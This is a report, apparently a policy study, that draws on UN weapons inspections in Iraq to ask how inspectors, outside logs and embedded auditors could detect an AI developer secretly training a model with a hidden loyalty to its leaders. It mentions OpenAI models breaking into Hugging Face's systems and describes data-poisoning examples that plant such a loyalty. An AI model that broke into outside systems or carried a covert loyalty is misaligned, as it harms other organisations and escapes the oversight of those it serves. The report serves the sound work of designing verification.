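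After 1992, teams repeatedly found nothing at sites where foreign intelligence agencies suspected hidden weapons. Some teams reached a site that was supposed to have had no warning and found that someone had just cleared it. Tucker mainly blames Iraqi counterintelligence. Iraqi agents bugged the inspectors' hotel rooms and offices, tapped their telephones, monitored their radios and placed spies on UNSCOM's staff. When Hussein Kamel met Rolf Ekéus in Jordan in August 1995, Kamel recognized UNSCOM's interpreter as one of his own agents.

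UNSCOM was slow to respond, which Tucker attributes to the UN's habit of sharing information freely. It eventually set aside secure rooms, restricted access to its reports and had inspectors use call signs instead of names on the radio. Secrecy also made it harder for teams to coordinate. UNMOVIC describes teams from different weapons fields arriving at the same site at the same time, and one team's "new" site turning out to be one that colleagues inspected regularly.

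When Tucker wrote in 1996, nobody outside Iraq could be sure how many weapons remained. It is now clear that many searches would have failed even with perfect secrecy, because the weapons were gone. Some of the tips were also wrong. UNSCOM suspected that a state plant north of Baghdad had an underground reactor, but the IAEA's tenth inspection searched the plant in detail and found no underground facility, according to a United Nations report. Kelley reports that French military divers also searched the Tigris for the water intakes of a reactor supposedly hidden beneath a housing complex, and found nothing.

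When inspectors found a building empty, they could not easily tell why. A freshly cleaned floor was suspicious, but an ordinary empty room could mean that the inspection plan had leaked, that the tip was wrong, or that Iraq's declaration was honest.

### Sensitive sites and palaces

By 1996 UNSCOM was concentrating on the security units it believed were still hiding weapons and records. That March a 43-member team looking for missile parts and papers ran into five blockades in ten days. On 8 March it tried to enter an Irrigation Ministry building in Baghdad. The inspectors camped outside for 18 hours and photographed everyone who came or went, until Ekéus and Tariq Aziz agreed that a smaller group could go in.

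The inspectors found an incinerator burning inside. Iraq's ambassador to the UN explained, "Every building has some kind of smoke coming out." Tucker reports that Charles Duelfer, then UNSCOM's deputy chairman, admitted afterward that any incriminating papers had probably been destroyed.

In June Iraq declared five Guard bases off limits, citing national security, and its soldiers aimed antiaircraft missiles at UNSCOM's helicopters. On 22 June Ekéus and Aziz reached a compromise, the "modalities for inspection of sensitive sites". If Iraq declared a site sensitive, only a small group of inspectors, normally four, could enter. In return, Iraq had to let them in at once, stop anyone else from entering or leaving, and keep the people inside from moving around.

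UNSCOM thus accepted smaller inspection teams in the hope of faster access. Richard Butler concluded that the original rules did not work, and in December 1997 he got Aziz to agree to larger teams at sites that needed them. A few days later, according to UNSCOM's *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission* (1998), Iraqi officials delayed entry to a sensitive site, let people come and go, and did not stop movement inside.

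Getting inside a building was not always enough for an effective inspection, either. UNSCOM's *Letter dated 22 January 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998) describes talks in which Butler complained that Iraqi staff had walked ahead of inspectors inside buildings, possibly to clear things away. Officials had also questioned chief inspectors about their colleagues' expertise and what they were looking for. Aziz replied that the escorts had known some of the inspectors for years and were naturally curious.

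The hardest dispute was over the presidential sites. Aziz told Butler in December 1997 that inspectors would never enter them. In January he named eight sites in four provinces, each a walled compound with many buildings. He would not supply a map because Iraq's enemies could use it to choose targets. He asked whether UNSCOM really believed that Iraq kept anthrax in the president's residences, and suggested that even if it had, the publicity would have led Iraq to move it by then.

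The UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, went to Baghdad and settled the dispute with a memorandum on 23 February 1998. Inspectors accompanied by senior diplomats toured all eight presidential sites from 25 March to 4 April and entered every building without incident. But Iraq had had months to prepare, and UNSCOM described the visit only as a baseline survey to provide data for later inspections that might come without notice. Iraq and UNSCOM could not agree on whether the inspectors had a right to come back.

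The ordinary sensitive sites yielded more. Iraq stopped one team in January because of its members' nationalities, but in March it let the same team inspect every site on its list, including the Defense Ministry. That month UNSCOM also obtained the 1993 Al Atheer paper, in which factory officials agreed to hide or destroy their records.

On 18 July 1998 a chief inspector found a document about chemical munitions at the headquarters of the Iraqi Air Force and looked at it briefly before an Iraqi official took it away. UNSCOM wanted the document to help it count Iraq's chemical weapons, according to its October 1998 report. Aziz said that Iraq would never hand it over, and on 5 August Iraq suspended cooperation on disarmament. In 1991 inspectors had kept the documents they had seized by staying in a car park until Iraq gave way, but by 1998 the Security Council was no longer united behind them.

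| Date | Place | Wait before entry | What the inspectors got |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September 1991 | First nuclear office building | None reported | Papers, which soldiers took back |
| 24 September 1991 | Second nuclear office building | None reported | Weapon design papers, after four days in the car park |
| July 1992 | Agriculture Ministry | 17 days | No reported find |
| 8 March 1996 | Irrigation Ministry | 18 hours | No reported find |
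| 11 March 1996 | Republican Guard barracks southeast of Baghdad | 11 hours | No reported find |
| 18 July 1998 | Air Force headquarters | None reported | A document, which an official took back |

In these cases inspectors found papers only where they got inside quickly. Six cases do not prove much, and some of the buildings with long waits may never have held any relevant papers. But even the shortest of those waits, 11 hours, was plenty of time to remove them.

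### The inspectors who stayed

While these confrontations made the news, other inspectors lived in Baghdad and repeatedly visited the same factories. UNSCOM began full monitoring of Iraq's missile plants on 17 August 1994. The monitoring was meant to prevent new weapons work at sites with legitimate uses, so it did not depend on finding anything hidden.

The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995) describes how the system worked after about a year. Resident experts had made over 450 unannounced inspections of missile sites. They had also installed over 40 video cameras at 16 sites, which they monitored from Baghdad, and they collected the tapes at least every 30 days. Tamper-proof tags on more than 120 pieces of equipment let them recognize a machine and notice if it moved. Three times a year, Iraq had to present a tenth of its permitted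 missiles, chosen by UNSCOM, so that inspectors could check that Iraq had not extended their range. At chemical plants, 19 devices sampled the air.

The cameras proved useful in 1995. In April UNSCOM told Iraq to destroy five key machines Iraq had bought to make and test engines for banned missiles, and to stop using them in the meantime. The cameras recorded plant staff still using the machines to make parts for current missile projects. Iraq then tried to delay the destruction. Ekéus reported the matter to the Security Council on 2 July, and the machines were destroyed by the end of the month. That summer inspectors at two chemical sites also caught Iraq moving and using four large pieces of tagged equipment without permission.

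The cameras caught less because everyone in the plants knew about them. UNMOVIC notes that Iraqis often avoided using a machine once a camera was pointed at it. Sunlight blinded some cameras at certain hours, dust covered lenses, and unreliable electricity left rooms dark at night. The useful cameras included those that recorded vehicles entering and leaving, and those that showed staff preparing for a visit that was supposed to be a surprise. But reviewing the tapes took a lot of time.

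Monitoring also needed Iraq's continued consent. When Iraq blocked inspections in November 1997, its staff moved equipment out of the cameras' view, and someone tampered with the cameras. Inspectors later found cut power cables at one site, which Iraqi officials blamed on a psychopath. UNSCOM found no direct evidence that anyone had used the equipment for forbidden work during the gap. Even in calmer months, keys went missing, tagged machines were moved, and at one site different teams were introduced to different directors general.

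The best evidence that monitoring deterred Iraq is the timing. According to UNMOVIC, Iraq tried to hide some forbidden missile projects in 1992 and 1993 but stopped them once monitoring was fully working. It resumed forbidden missile work only between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country. Sanctions were in force through all three periods, so they cannot easily explain why the work stopped and resumed. Kamel and other senior Iraqis also told interviewers that the inspections had deterred them. However, UNMOVIC was judging its own profession, and Kamel had reasons to please his hosts.

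Iraq continued some work under cover of permitted projects. In 1995 UNSCOM learned that Iraq was again buying missile equipment abroad through middlemen and front companies, and that it usually claimed, falsely, to have bought the goods at home. Iraq also kept developing the Al Samoud missile, designed for a range just under the 150-kilometer limit, using imported parts that UNSCOM had told it not to use. Its engineers kept their skills while under inspection. *Lessons from UNSCOM/IAEA applicable to nuclear arms control*, a paper from the US weapons laboratory at Livermore, concludes that inspection and monitoring can at best deter a determined government or detect what it does.

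The nuclear inspectors ran a similar system, with about 1,500 visits and interviews between 1994 and 1998 and a list of serial numbers for machine tools all over Iraq. Kelley writes, with some irony, that the Action Team and the Iraqi directorate that dealt with it settled into a comfortable relationship because each owed its existence to the other.

UNMOVIC's inspectors worked much faster when they arrived in 2002. Between 27 November 2002 and 18 March 2003 they made 731 inspections of 411 sites, including palaces, farms and private homes. No UN team had visited 88 of the sites before. At more than six inspections a day, the inspectors had little time to follow anything up, and UNMOVIC believes that with more time they could have settled many of the questions that arose. They found no hidden stockpiles. Some of them searched for underground rooms with ground-penetrating radar and found nothing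 significant, but the searches helped them check tips from governments.

### Making sense of the papers

Inspectors still had to verify the documents they seized. UNMOVIC recalls that Iraqis gave inspectors forged and misleading papers, as well as genuine drafts, rough notes and diary entries that did not necessarily record what had happened. Inspectors learned to trust a document only when other evidence matched it. The reports seized in September 1991 were unusually well corroborated because Iraq itself vouched for them.

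Translation caused errors that were harder to notice. A second translation of a document often differed from the first, sometimes markedly. Arabic varies from country to country, most of the UN's interpreters were not Iraqi, and few had a background in missile guidance or microbiology. A mistranslated phrase could pass from one report to the next until inspectors treated it as established fact. Translating everything twice would have caught many of these errors, but nobody had time to do that for an archive as large as the Haidar farm documents.

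UNSCOM also lost some documents, and others were stolen. Its founders had planned for a short mission and never set up a proper registry, and neither UNSCOM nor UNMOVIC ever got one to work well. During an evacuation in 1998, inspectors destroyed their computers' hard drives because they could not take the drives with them. The Action Team kept better records. Its last leader had its papers and about 15,000 photographs scanned and linked in databases, which Kelley says researchers can still use.

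The Action Team obtained some files on eight-inch floppy disks for Wang word processors, but had no machine that could read them. It hired the Iraqi directorate responsible for dealing with inspectors to copy and translate the files. The inspectors saw only the directorate's version, which contained dull administrative material.

By 2002 UNMOVIC had computer specialists who copied data at Iraqi sites and searched it for key words at headquarters. They found useful information about purchases for the missile program. But the searches depended on choosing the right words, and there were never enough translators to read the results. Iraq had also given its programs innocent names that kept changing. Tucker mentions that the nuclear weapons program was called "Petrochemical Project 3", so a search for "nuclear" would have missed any file that used only that name.

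The IAEA used a more careful method in early 2003, when a team with French and American forensic specialists made a series of visits to trading companies in Baghdad. The visits surprised Iraqi officials, who were used to inspections of factories and test sites. The inspectors brought their own copiers and generators. They copied each hard drive in full and took the copy away, because if they had searched the files on the spot, anyone helping them would have seen the search terms and worked out what they suspected.

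The French specialists made a second copy of each drive and left it with the Iraqi authorities under an IAEA seal. They also computed a checksum of the data, which would expose any alteration. If the inspectors later claimed to have found something incriminating, Iraq could compare the two copies and show whether anyone had planted it. The Iraqis objected briefly and then agreed, since they expected the files to clear them. Kelley reports that the searches revealed no nuclear purchases.

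### Can an inspection be fast enough?

After this experience, UNMOVIC doubted that inspections, "no matter how fast and targeted they may be", could ever prevent a government from hiding or destroying documents. It also thought inspectors were unlikely to uncover a secret program through documents alone.

Events in 1991 support the first doubt. Security units had started collecting the most important records that spring and summer, so much of the hiding was over before the September raids. The inspectors missed most of the archive. They obtained more than half a million pages, most of them about the nuclear program, only in August 1995, when Iraq led them to the Haidar farm.

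The raids still succeeded because the inspectors did not need the whole archive. Two progress reports were enough to make Iraq admit that it had misdescribed Al Atheer, and they gave later teams questions to ask. A program that employs thousands of people produces more copies of its papers than a few trusted officers can collect, and if they miss one important copy, it can show inspectors a lot of what the program is hiding.

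The September raids also depended on advantages that inspectors seldom had again. They knew which buildings to enter, their searchers could read the files, and the Security Council backed them through a four-day siege. Most importantly, there was a large nuclear program to find. A raid that finds nothing is much harder to interpret, since the papers may have been moved beforehand or may never have existed. UNMOVIC saw more promise in records held abroad by suppliers and foreign banks, which Iraq could not destroy, although inspectors could not always get them.

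## Would surprise inspection and seizure work on a company's servers?

Surprise alone would probably not be enough. Anyone with the right password can delete a file in seconds, even from another country, before inspectors reach the servers. But deletion often leaves traces, and other firms hold copies of much of the data. European competition authorities have long experience of raiding companies for digital records, and their cases suggest that inspectors should ask those firms to preserve their copies before the raid. It would help even more if the company had been sending a log of its training to an outsider since before it came under suspicion.

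### Who can change the evidence, and how fast

The table describes a typical large AI developer. Practices vary from company to company.

| Evidence | Who can alter it | How fast | Where else a copy may exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and its earlier versions | The post-training team; storage administrators | Minutes | Backups; the firms that supplied the data |
| Code history | A few administrators | Minutes | Engineers' laptops; the code-hosting company |
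| Job and access logs | Administrators; the security team | Minutes | Security vendors; the cloud provider |
| Saved model versions | The training team; storage administrators | Minutes to delete, much longer to fake | Backups; cloud companies that serve the model |
| Messages | Senders, recipients and administrators | Seconds | Recipients' devices; the messaging provider |
| Contracts | Legal and finance staff | Minutes | The other party |

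Training data, the most direct evidence of a hidden loyalty, can be easy to copy. A million written examples of 5 kilobytes each take up 5 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Getting the version the company used is harder, because teams constantly revise these datasets and may keep only the latest one.

Code history is harder to falsify than it looks. Git, the most widely used system for storing code, gives every saved version an identifier computed from its contents and the previous version's identifier. If an administrator rewrites an old entry, its identifier and every later one change, so they no longer match the copies on engineers' laptops. The code would show which dataset a training run was supposed to load, but usually not what the dataset contained.

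Access logs and job logs record what ran on a company's computers, but honest companies routinely let old ones expire to save money. A missing log from six months ago is therefore weak evidence of concealment.

A company can delete a saved model version, or checkpoint, in a moment, but making a convincing fake requires a new training run. Inspectors would need earlier checkpoints as well as the last one. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) warns that some misbehavior is visible midway through training and no longer visible in the finished model. Copying so many checkpoints would be slow. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 terabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, one copy takes about 27 minutes and a hundred checkpoints take almost two days. Competition inspectors have had similar problems on a smaller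 scale. An EU paper published by the OECD (2018) mentions slow downloads and old backups that a company no longer has the hardware to read.

Inspectors are most likely to find the order itself in messages. Every recipient has a copy, but in a small conspiracy the recipients are also suspects. Contracts are a safer source because the other party keeps a copy, and a supplier's records can expose much more than the contract.

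### How European competition inspectors work

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, raids companies it suspects of fixing prices or breaking other competition rules. Its *Explanatory note on Commission inspections pursuant to Article 20(4)* (2024) describes the procedure. The Commission first adopts a formal decision under a 2003 regulation, and this decision legally requires the company to submit to the inspection. Inspectors hand over a certified copy of the decision when they arrive. They do not have to justify the decision or add to what it says about the subject of the inspection.

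The company may call its lawyers, but the inspectors can enter without them, choose which offices to work in, and allow only a short delay before they start reading. They may search cloud services, servers, laptops, phones and backup tapes, as well as any personal devices that employees use for work and have on the premises. Under what the Commission calls the "access principle", inspectors may see whatever the company itself can reach, wherever the server is.

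The company also has to help. Inspectors can tell its technical staff to block a user's account, disconnect running computers from the network, hand over administrator rights, or turn on a "litigation hold", a setting that stops a system from deleting records. They can then demand log files to check that the staff complied. Inspectors can use forensic software to copy storage devices, including any deleted data it can recover, and may examine the copy instead of the original. If the search runs overnight, they can seal rooms and records.

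When even that isn't enough time, inspectors take the unsearched copy to Brussels in a sealed envelope and invite the company to be there when they open it. The company receives a copy of everything that goes into the case file, and it can object that a document is irrelevant or protected by legal privilege. Inspectors wipe their own drives before they leave. An AI developer would insist on similar protections, because its weights and methods would be very valuable to a competitor.

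From the moment the company receives the decision, it must preserve its records. Deleting them, even negligently, can bring a fine of up to 1 percent of the previous year's turnover. A surprise inspection therefore gives inspectors a fixed time after which any deletion may be an offense, whereas UN inspectors in Iraq could rarely tell when someone had emptied a room.

### How companies have obstructed inspections

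In 2023 the European Commission inspected International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF), which makes ingredients for perfumes and food. A senior employee who knew about the inspection deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor. According to the Commission's *Questions and answers on the Commission's decision to fine IFF* (2024), its specialists found signs of the deletion when they examined the phone and recovered the messages. On 24 June 2024 the Commission fined IFF €15.9 million, or 0.15 percent of its turnover. The fine would have been twice as large if IFF had not admitted the deletion on the spot and helped restore the data the same day.

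In January 2008 the Commission imposed a larger fine, €38 million, on the German energy company E.ON Energie for a broken seal. In May 2006 inspectors in Munich had locked documents in a room overnight and put a plastic sticker on the door that permanently shows the word VOID if anyone peels it off. The word was visible the next morning. Out-Law News reports that 20 other keys to the room were in circulation. E.ON argued that the seal might have been defective, but the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *E.ON Energie AG v Commission* (2012) that a company needs evidence for such a claim, because otherwise inspectors could never rely on seals.

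A court could reason the same way about a checksum that no longer matched. But the rule could also punish an honest company for carelessness, because breaking the seal was an offense regardless of what happened to the documents, and negligence was enough.

Inspectors who order a company to block an account depend on the company to keep it blocked. The Commission fined two Czech energy companies €2.5 million on 28 March 2012 for obstruction after someone gained access to a blocked email account and diverted the incoming mail, according to the legal news service Mondaq.

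Uber, the ride-hailing company, stopped investigators from seeing its data. In May 2015 about ten investigators from Quebec's tax authority entered its Montreal office with a warrant. According to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Uber’s Secret Tool for Keeping the Cops in the Dark* (2018), Uber had trained its managers abroad to page headquarters in San Francisco when investigators arrived, and staff there quickly logged off every computer in the Montreal office. The Drive, citing Bloomberg's reporting, adds that the investigators left without the documents they had come for. Uber reportedly used this remote logoff tool until late 2016 in several cities, including Paris, Brussels and Hong Kong. The Associated Press' *Uber used secret technology to hinder investigations in Montreal and other cities* reports that the company confirmed the tool had existed and said it no longer used it.

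Uber's case is the closest of these to an AI developer's. The Montreal computers gave access to data, but people in another country controlled that access. Investigators would have needed control of the central accounts before anyone could page San Francisco. Remote locking also has legitimate uses, such as protecting a stolen laptop, so inspectors should expect any AI company to have it.

The European fines for obstruction are small compared with the fines for the violations a company might be hiding. Breaking the competition rules can cost up to 10 percent of turnover, while obstruction costs at most 1 percent. Even if inspectors are certain to catch the obstruction and impose the maximum, a company gains on average if obstructing lowers its chance of a 10 percent fine by more than 10 percentage points, because a tenth of 10 percent is 1 percent. At the rate E.ON paid, 0.14 percent of turnover,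 the threshold is only 1.4 points.

This arithmetic leaves out the damage to a company's reputation, and the Commission has sometimes increased the main fine because of obstruction. But a company's shareholders pay its fines, so executives who had secretly made a model loyal to themselves would have far more to lose from exposure than from a fine.

### Preserving the copies first

Inspectors could avoid most of this race by going first to firms that hold copies of the evidence and have no reason to hide it. A preservation order requires such a firm to keep the data it has, without yet handing it over. The authorities could serve these orders on the cloud provider, the backup provider, the code host and the messaging service, and forbid them to warn their customer. Later deletions would then destroy only the company's own copies. The inspectors would go to the company as soon as the providers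 confirmed that they had preserved the data, since every firm that knows about the investigation could leak it.

Preservation has limits. If the provider holds only encrypted data, the data is safe, but the company still has the keys needed to read it. A developer that runs its own data centers may not keep its most important files with an outside provider. A preservation order also cannot recover logs that expired before it was served.

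Once inside, inspectors would copy and checksum the files and leave a duplicate behind, much as the IAEA did in Baghdad in 2003. If they didn't have time to copy every checkpoint, they could compute checksums for all of them and copy a few, though a checksum can't restore a file that the company later deletes. They would need to use their own software, since the company could otherwise report false checksums.

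### A log that the company does not hold

A standing log sends records out of the company before anyone knows that they will matter. The company's training system could automatically send an entry to an outside holder whenever somebody starts a job, changes a dataset or saves a checkpoint. Each entry needs only the time, the account, and checksums of the data, code and weights. A modern checksum is typically 32 bytes long, however large the file, and nobody can reconstruct the file from it, so the company can keep its secrets.

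Each entry can also include the checksum of the one before:

checksum of entry *n* = checksum(contents of entry *n* + checksum of entry *n* − 1)

Changing an old entry then changes every checksum after it, so an outsider who keeps only the latest checksum can detect a change to any earlier entry. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests a related tool for code, a cryptographically signed ledger that auditors could examine later. Scher expects companies to accept recordkeeping more readily than they would accept resident auditors, but considers it weaker evidence.

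It is weaker because an outside log proves only that the company sent certain entries at certain times. The company could send false ones, or train a model on computers that send nothing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes several ways to catch this. AI chips could record their own activity, devices on the network could capture the data passing between chips, and auditors could rerun part of the training to check that the declared data and code produce the declared weights. A company could probably get around the technical versions until researchers do much more work on them. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) likewise think that inspectors visiting a data center would probably need chips with activity logs to detect forbidden training.

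### One training run, checked in two ways

Suppose a company post-trains a model from 1 to 10 March. On 4 March someone adds examples to the dataset that make the model loyal to the chief executive. After the run, that person deletes the altered version and leaves the original in place. The company releases the model in April. In late May a former employee raises the alarm, and on 1 June inspectors arrive without warning and stay for a day.

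They find the original dataset, which is clean, and code specifying that the run should use it. The job logs from March may have expired. If the checkpoints from 3 and 5 March survive, the inspectors can copy both and compare how the two models treat the chief executive, although Lamerton and Roger's experiments suggest that a narrow loyalty would be easy to miss this way. Their best chance may be a message on somebody's phone, or an engineer who has not yet had time to agree on a story with colleagues.

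One day would also be very little time. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit AI safety groups, went to OpenAI to investigate how its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators planned to spend two days on site but spent six. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review, and spent about $400,000 on AI analysis of them. They could not query the model involved, even though OpenAI had agreed to the investigation.

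An outside log would show that the dataset's checksum changed on 4 March, which account changed it, and which checkpoints followed, without containing any of the data. Teams change datasets all the time, so this alone would not justify an accusation. But auditors could ask for the file with the new checksum. If the company produced the original dataset instead, the checksums would not match. If it said the file was gone, it would have to explain why it had deleted that version and kept the others.

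| Question | One-day visit on 1 June | Standing outside log |
|---|---|---|
| Did the dataset change during the run? | Only if old versions or logs survive | Yes, with the time |
| What did the added examples say? | Only if a copy survives | Unknown |
| Who made the change? | Perhaps, from logs, phones and interviews | The account, though not necessarily the person |
| Who ordered it? | Perhaps, from messages and interviews | Unknown |
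| Did the released model come from this run? | Only if the final checkpoint survives | Yes, if auditors can compute the checksum of the model in use |

The inspectors would do best with both, using the log to decide which files to demand on the day of the inspection. The log would also help an innocent company. If the change on 4 March had been an ordinary correction, the company could show the auditors the matching file and settle the question in an afternoon. Iraq could not produce such evidence for the weapons it had secretly destroyed, even when it was telling the truth.

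### Auditors who stay

An auditor who already works in the building doesn't need to arrive by surprise. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, and US bank examiners work permanently inside the largest banks.

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies endorsed something similar. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised an outside team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of internal risk staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised employee-level access. Charnock and colleagues recommend that these "embedded assessments" run continuously and that the auditors publish detailed reports at least quarterly. A company that refused a request for information would have to give a specific reason. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the company's board and, as the system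 matured, to a government body.

In the first trial, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors the AI agents that work inside the company, and found several flaws that Anthropic had not known about. METR thought some of them would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without technical knowledge of Anthropic's systems. That is a good reason to let auditors stay long enough to learn how a company's systems work.

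OpenAI began a larger pilot in November with four organizations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside the company for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Depending on the assessment, the teams may see checkpoints, source code and training data, which an investigator of a hidden loyalty would want. But they see only selected material within an agreed scope. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the access falls short of the pledge.

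Residents could also make surprise checks easier. Charnock and colleagues point out that unannounced visits are difficult to organize because the company may first have to vet the visitors, issue them computers and arrange supervision. A resident has already completed these steps and, with broad enough permissions, could pick a training run at random on any day and ask to see its data.

Employees may censor themselves around the auditors or move sensitive conversations elsewhere, as Iraqi technicians avoided machines with cameras pointed at them. Auditors may also grow too friendly with their hosts, so Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating auditors and making them wait before taking a job at a company they have assessed. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies to admit several organizations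 at once and never to make payment depend on the findings.

The companies designed these arrangements to find out whether their models misbehave or their safeguards fail, and assumed that their own leaders would want to know. Some of the terms would work badly if the leaders were the suspects. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a security flaw, but it would warn a guilty executive. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, though not simply because a finding is unfavorable.

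The rule on testimony is more troublesome. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that it cannot publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so publicly and explain how that limits its conclusions. But if an engineer told Apollo that the chief executive had ordered a hidden loyalty, and Apollo could find no other proof, it could not publish the accusation unless OpenAI attested to it.

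## How did purchase records expose a hidden program, and what would expose a company's?

Purchase records helped force Iraq to admit that it had made biological weapons agents. Iraq had cleaned out its own sites, but foreign companies still knew what they had sold it, and by early 1995 UNSCOM could show that 17 tonnes of food for bacteria were missing. Purchase records could also expose a large secret training run at an AI company, because somebody has to supply all the computing power it needs. They probably wouldn't expose a hidden loyalty in a model, which a few people could add with a few hundred dollars' worth of computing and some examples they wrote themselves.

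### The material balance

The material balance that UNSCOM used to check Iraq's missiles can be rearranged to show how much is missing. UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1996) also counts what Iraq had produced itself, so the full calculation is:

acquired + produced − used − destroyed − held = unexplained

If every entry is right, the result is zero. A positive result means something is missing or an entry is wrong. A negative result matters just as much, because it means Iraq got rid of more than it admitted having.

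The method also works on the materials needed to make a weapon. Inspectors can count these even if they can't find the weapon or don't know whether it ever existed. As with the missiles, they have reason to distrust the amounts recorded as used and destroyed, because those figures usually come from the suspect alone.

### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth media

Growth media are mixtures of nutrients that laboratories use to grow bacteria. Hospitals need them to diagnose infections, so it isn't suspicious for a country to buy some.

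In March 1995 Iraq gave UNSCOM a new "full, final and complete" account of its biological work, which described ten people at one site who had written ten research papers. UNSCOM thought the account was so far from the truth that it didn't try to verify it. UNSCOM already knew about the growth media, a discovery that *New Era Threat* dates to late 1994. According to UNMOVIC's *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005), inspectors identified a supplier from the original packaging of materials they had found in Iraq, and the supplier told them what types and quantities Iraq had bought.

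In December 1994 UNSCOM also wrote to several governments to ask about sales of biological materials. JTA's *Israeli intelligence helped U.N. obtain Iraqi confession* reports that Israel supplied copies of records showing that a British company sold Iraq 10 tonnes of media. Those 10 tonnes would have been only part of the total, which came from a British and a Swiss company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq List Censored to Protect the Innocent and the Helpful*.

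UNSCOM set out its case in a report the United Nations published in April 1995. In 1988 an Iraqi government purchasing agency imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth media. Iraq said they were for hospital laboratories, but by its own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms of all such media a year. At that rate the shipment would have lasted at least 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four or five.

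Inspectors found about 22 tonnes still in storage.

| Entry | Iraq's account (tonnes) | What UNSCOM could confirm (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Acquired in 1988 | 39 | 39 |
| Produced in Iraq | 0 | 0 |
| Used | Not known | 0 |
| Destroyed | Up to 17, in riots | 0 |
| Held | 22 | 22 |
| Unexplained | 0 | 17 |

Hospital use could not have accounted for the gap. Iraq's hospitals would have consumed at most 1.4 tonnes from 1988 to 1994, even if they had used nothing but this shipment.

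Iraq said the size of the order was a one-time mistake. UNSCOM checked this against the packaging. Media spoil quickly once a package is open, so hospitals normally receive them in packs of a kilogram or less. This order had come in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. It also left out the types that hospitals use most. Meanwhile, the Ministry of Health kept buying small packs through its own import office. Its purchases included a few kilograms of two media only months after the purchasing agency had bought 2¼ tonnes of the same two. UNSCOM also had information about more purchases in 1989 and 1990, and found more large packages.

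Iraq said that it had sent the missing 17 tonnes of media to hospitals around the country in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of them, along with the paperwork, after the Gulf War. There had been riots, and a looted storeroom would have been unremarkable. But in Iraq's account, none of the media had gone to regions without riots, such as Baghdad. No one had tried to resupply the hospitals either, although plenty of the same media were in storage in good condition. Iraq produced documents to show that a Ministry of Health store had received the media and passed some of them on, but later admitted that it had "recreated" these documents.

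Iraq also gave conflicting accounts of some equipment. It said that the bombing of Salman Pak, its declared research site, had destroyed four machines for filling containers, but it had earlier declared that it moved all the equipment out before the bombing and lost none.

UNSCOM concluded that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had bought the media for biological weapons and used some of them. The evidence did not support a much stronger conclusion, because the balance showed that 17 tonnes were missing and that Iraq was lying about them, but not what Iraq had done with them.

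### The admission of 1 July 1995

At the end of May Iraq refused even to meet UNSCOM's biological experts. Tariq Aziz said that Iraq would discuss the subject in late June if it saw a prospect of relief from sanctions. On 1 July, in a brief oral presentation, Iraq admitted for the first time that it had run an offensive biological weapons program and made large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam, but it denied putting them into weapons. Hussein Kamel left Baghdad five weeks later, on 7 August, so his defection cannot explain this admission.

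UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned in the course of the work* attributes Iraq's admission to pressure from inspectors who had information about the growth media. According to the United Nations note of October 1995, Aziz told Ekéus that Iraq went ahead because it had found UNSCOM's June report positive enough. The two explanations are compatible, because the missing media had made denial hard to sustain and Iraq hoped that a confession would help to end the sanctions.

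Iraq admitted little more than the evidence already implied. The missing media suggested that it had produced biological agents but could not show whether it had filled any weapons, so Iraq admitted production and denied filling weapons. When inspectors read its draft declaration later in July, they strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted its figures for production and media use to account for the missing amount. UNSCOM had published that amount in April, so Iraq knew the number it had to reach. In August, after Kamel had defected, Iraq withdrew this version too and admitted that it had filled weapons.

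### Records that Iraq could not reach

UNMOVIC counted more than 200 foreign suppliers that provided important technology, equipment or materials for Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programs between the mid-1970s and 1990. About 80 branches of foreign banks handled the payments, and dozens of shipping companies moved the goods. A single purchase could leave a tender, an offer, a contract, insurance papers, a letter of credit and customs forms, with copies in several countries, and Iraq could destroy only the copies it held.

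Iraq had tried to disguise many of these purchases. As export controls tightened in the 1980s, it bought through chains of brokers, gave false certificates about who would use the goods, and routed shipments through several countries. When sellers would accept cash, Iraq sometimes used it to avoid a paper trail. Officials, mostly from its intelligence service, handed over the money abroad. The chains of brokers hid the buyer from the manufacturer, but each extra broker and bank account was another place where an investigator might find a record. The Los Angeles Times reports that inspectors often exposed middlemen by asking suppliers what they had sold to whom and cross-checking the answers.

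Suppliers could also describe orders they had never filled. UNMOVIC found this especially useful for missiles, because Iraq's requests revealed its intentions. In biology, one potential supplier confirmed that Iraq's purchasing agency had tried to order particularly dangerous strains of bacteria, though Iraq flatly denied it.

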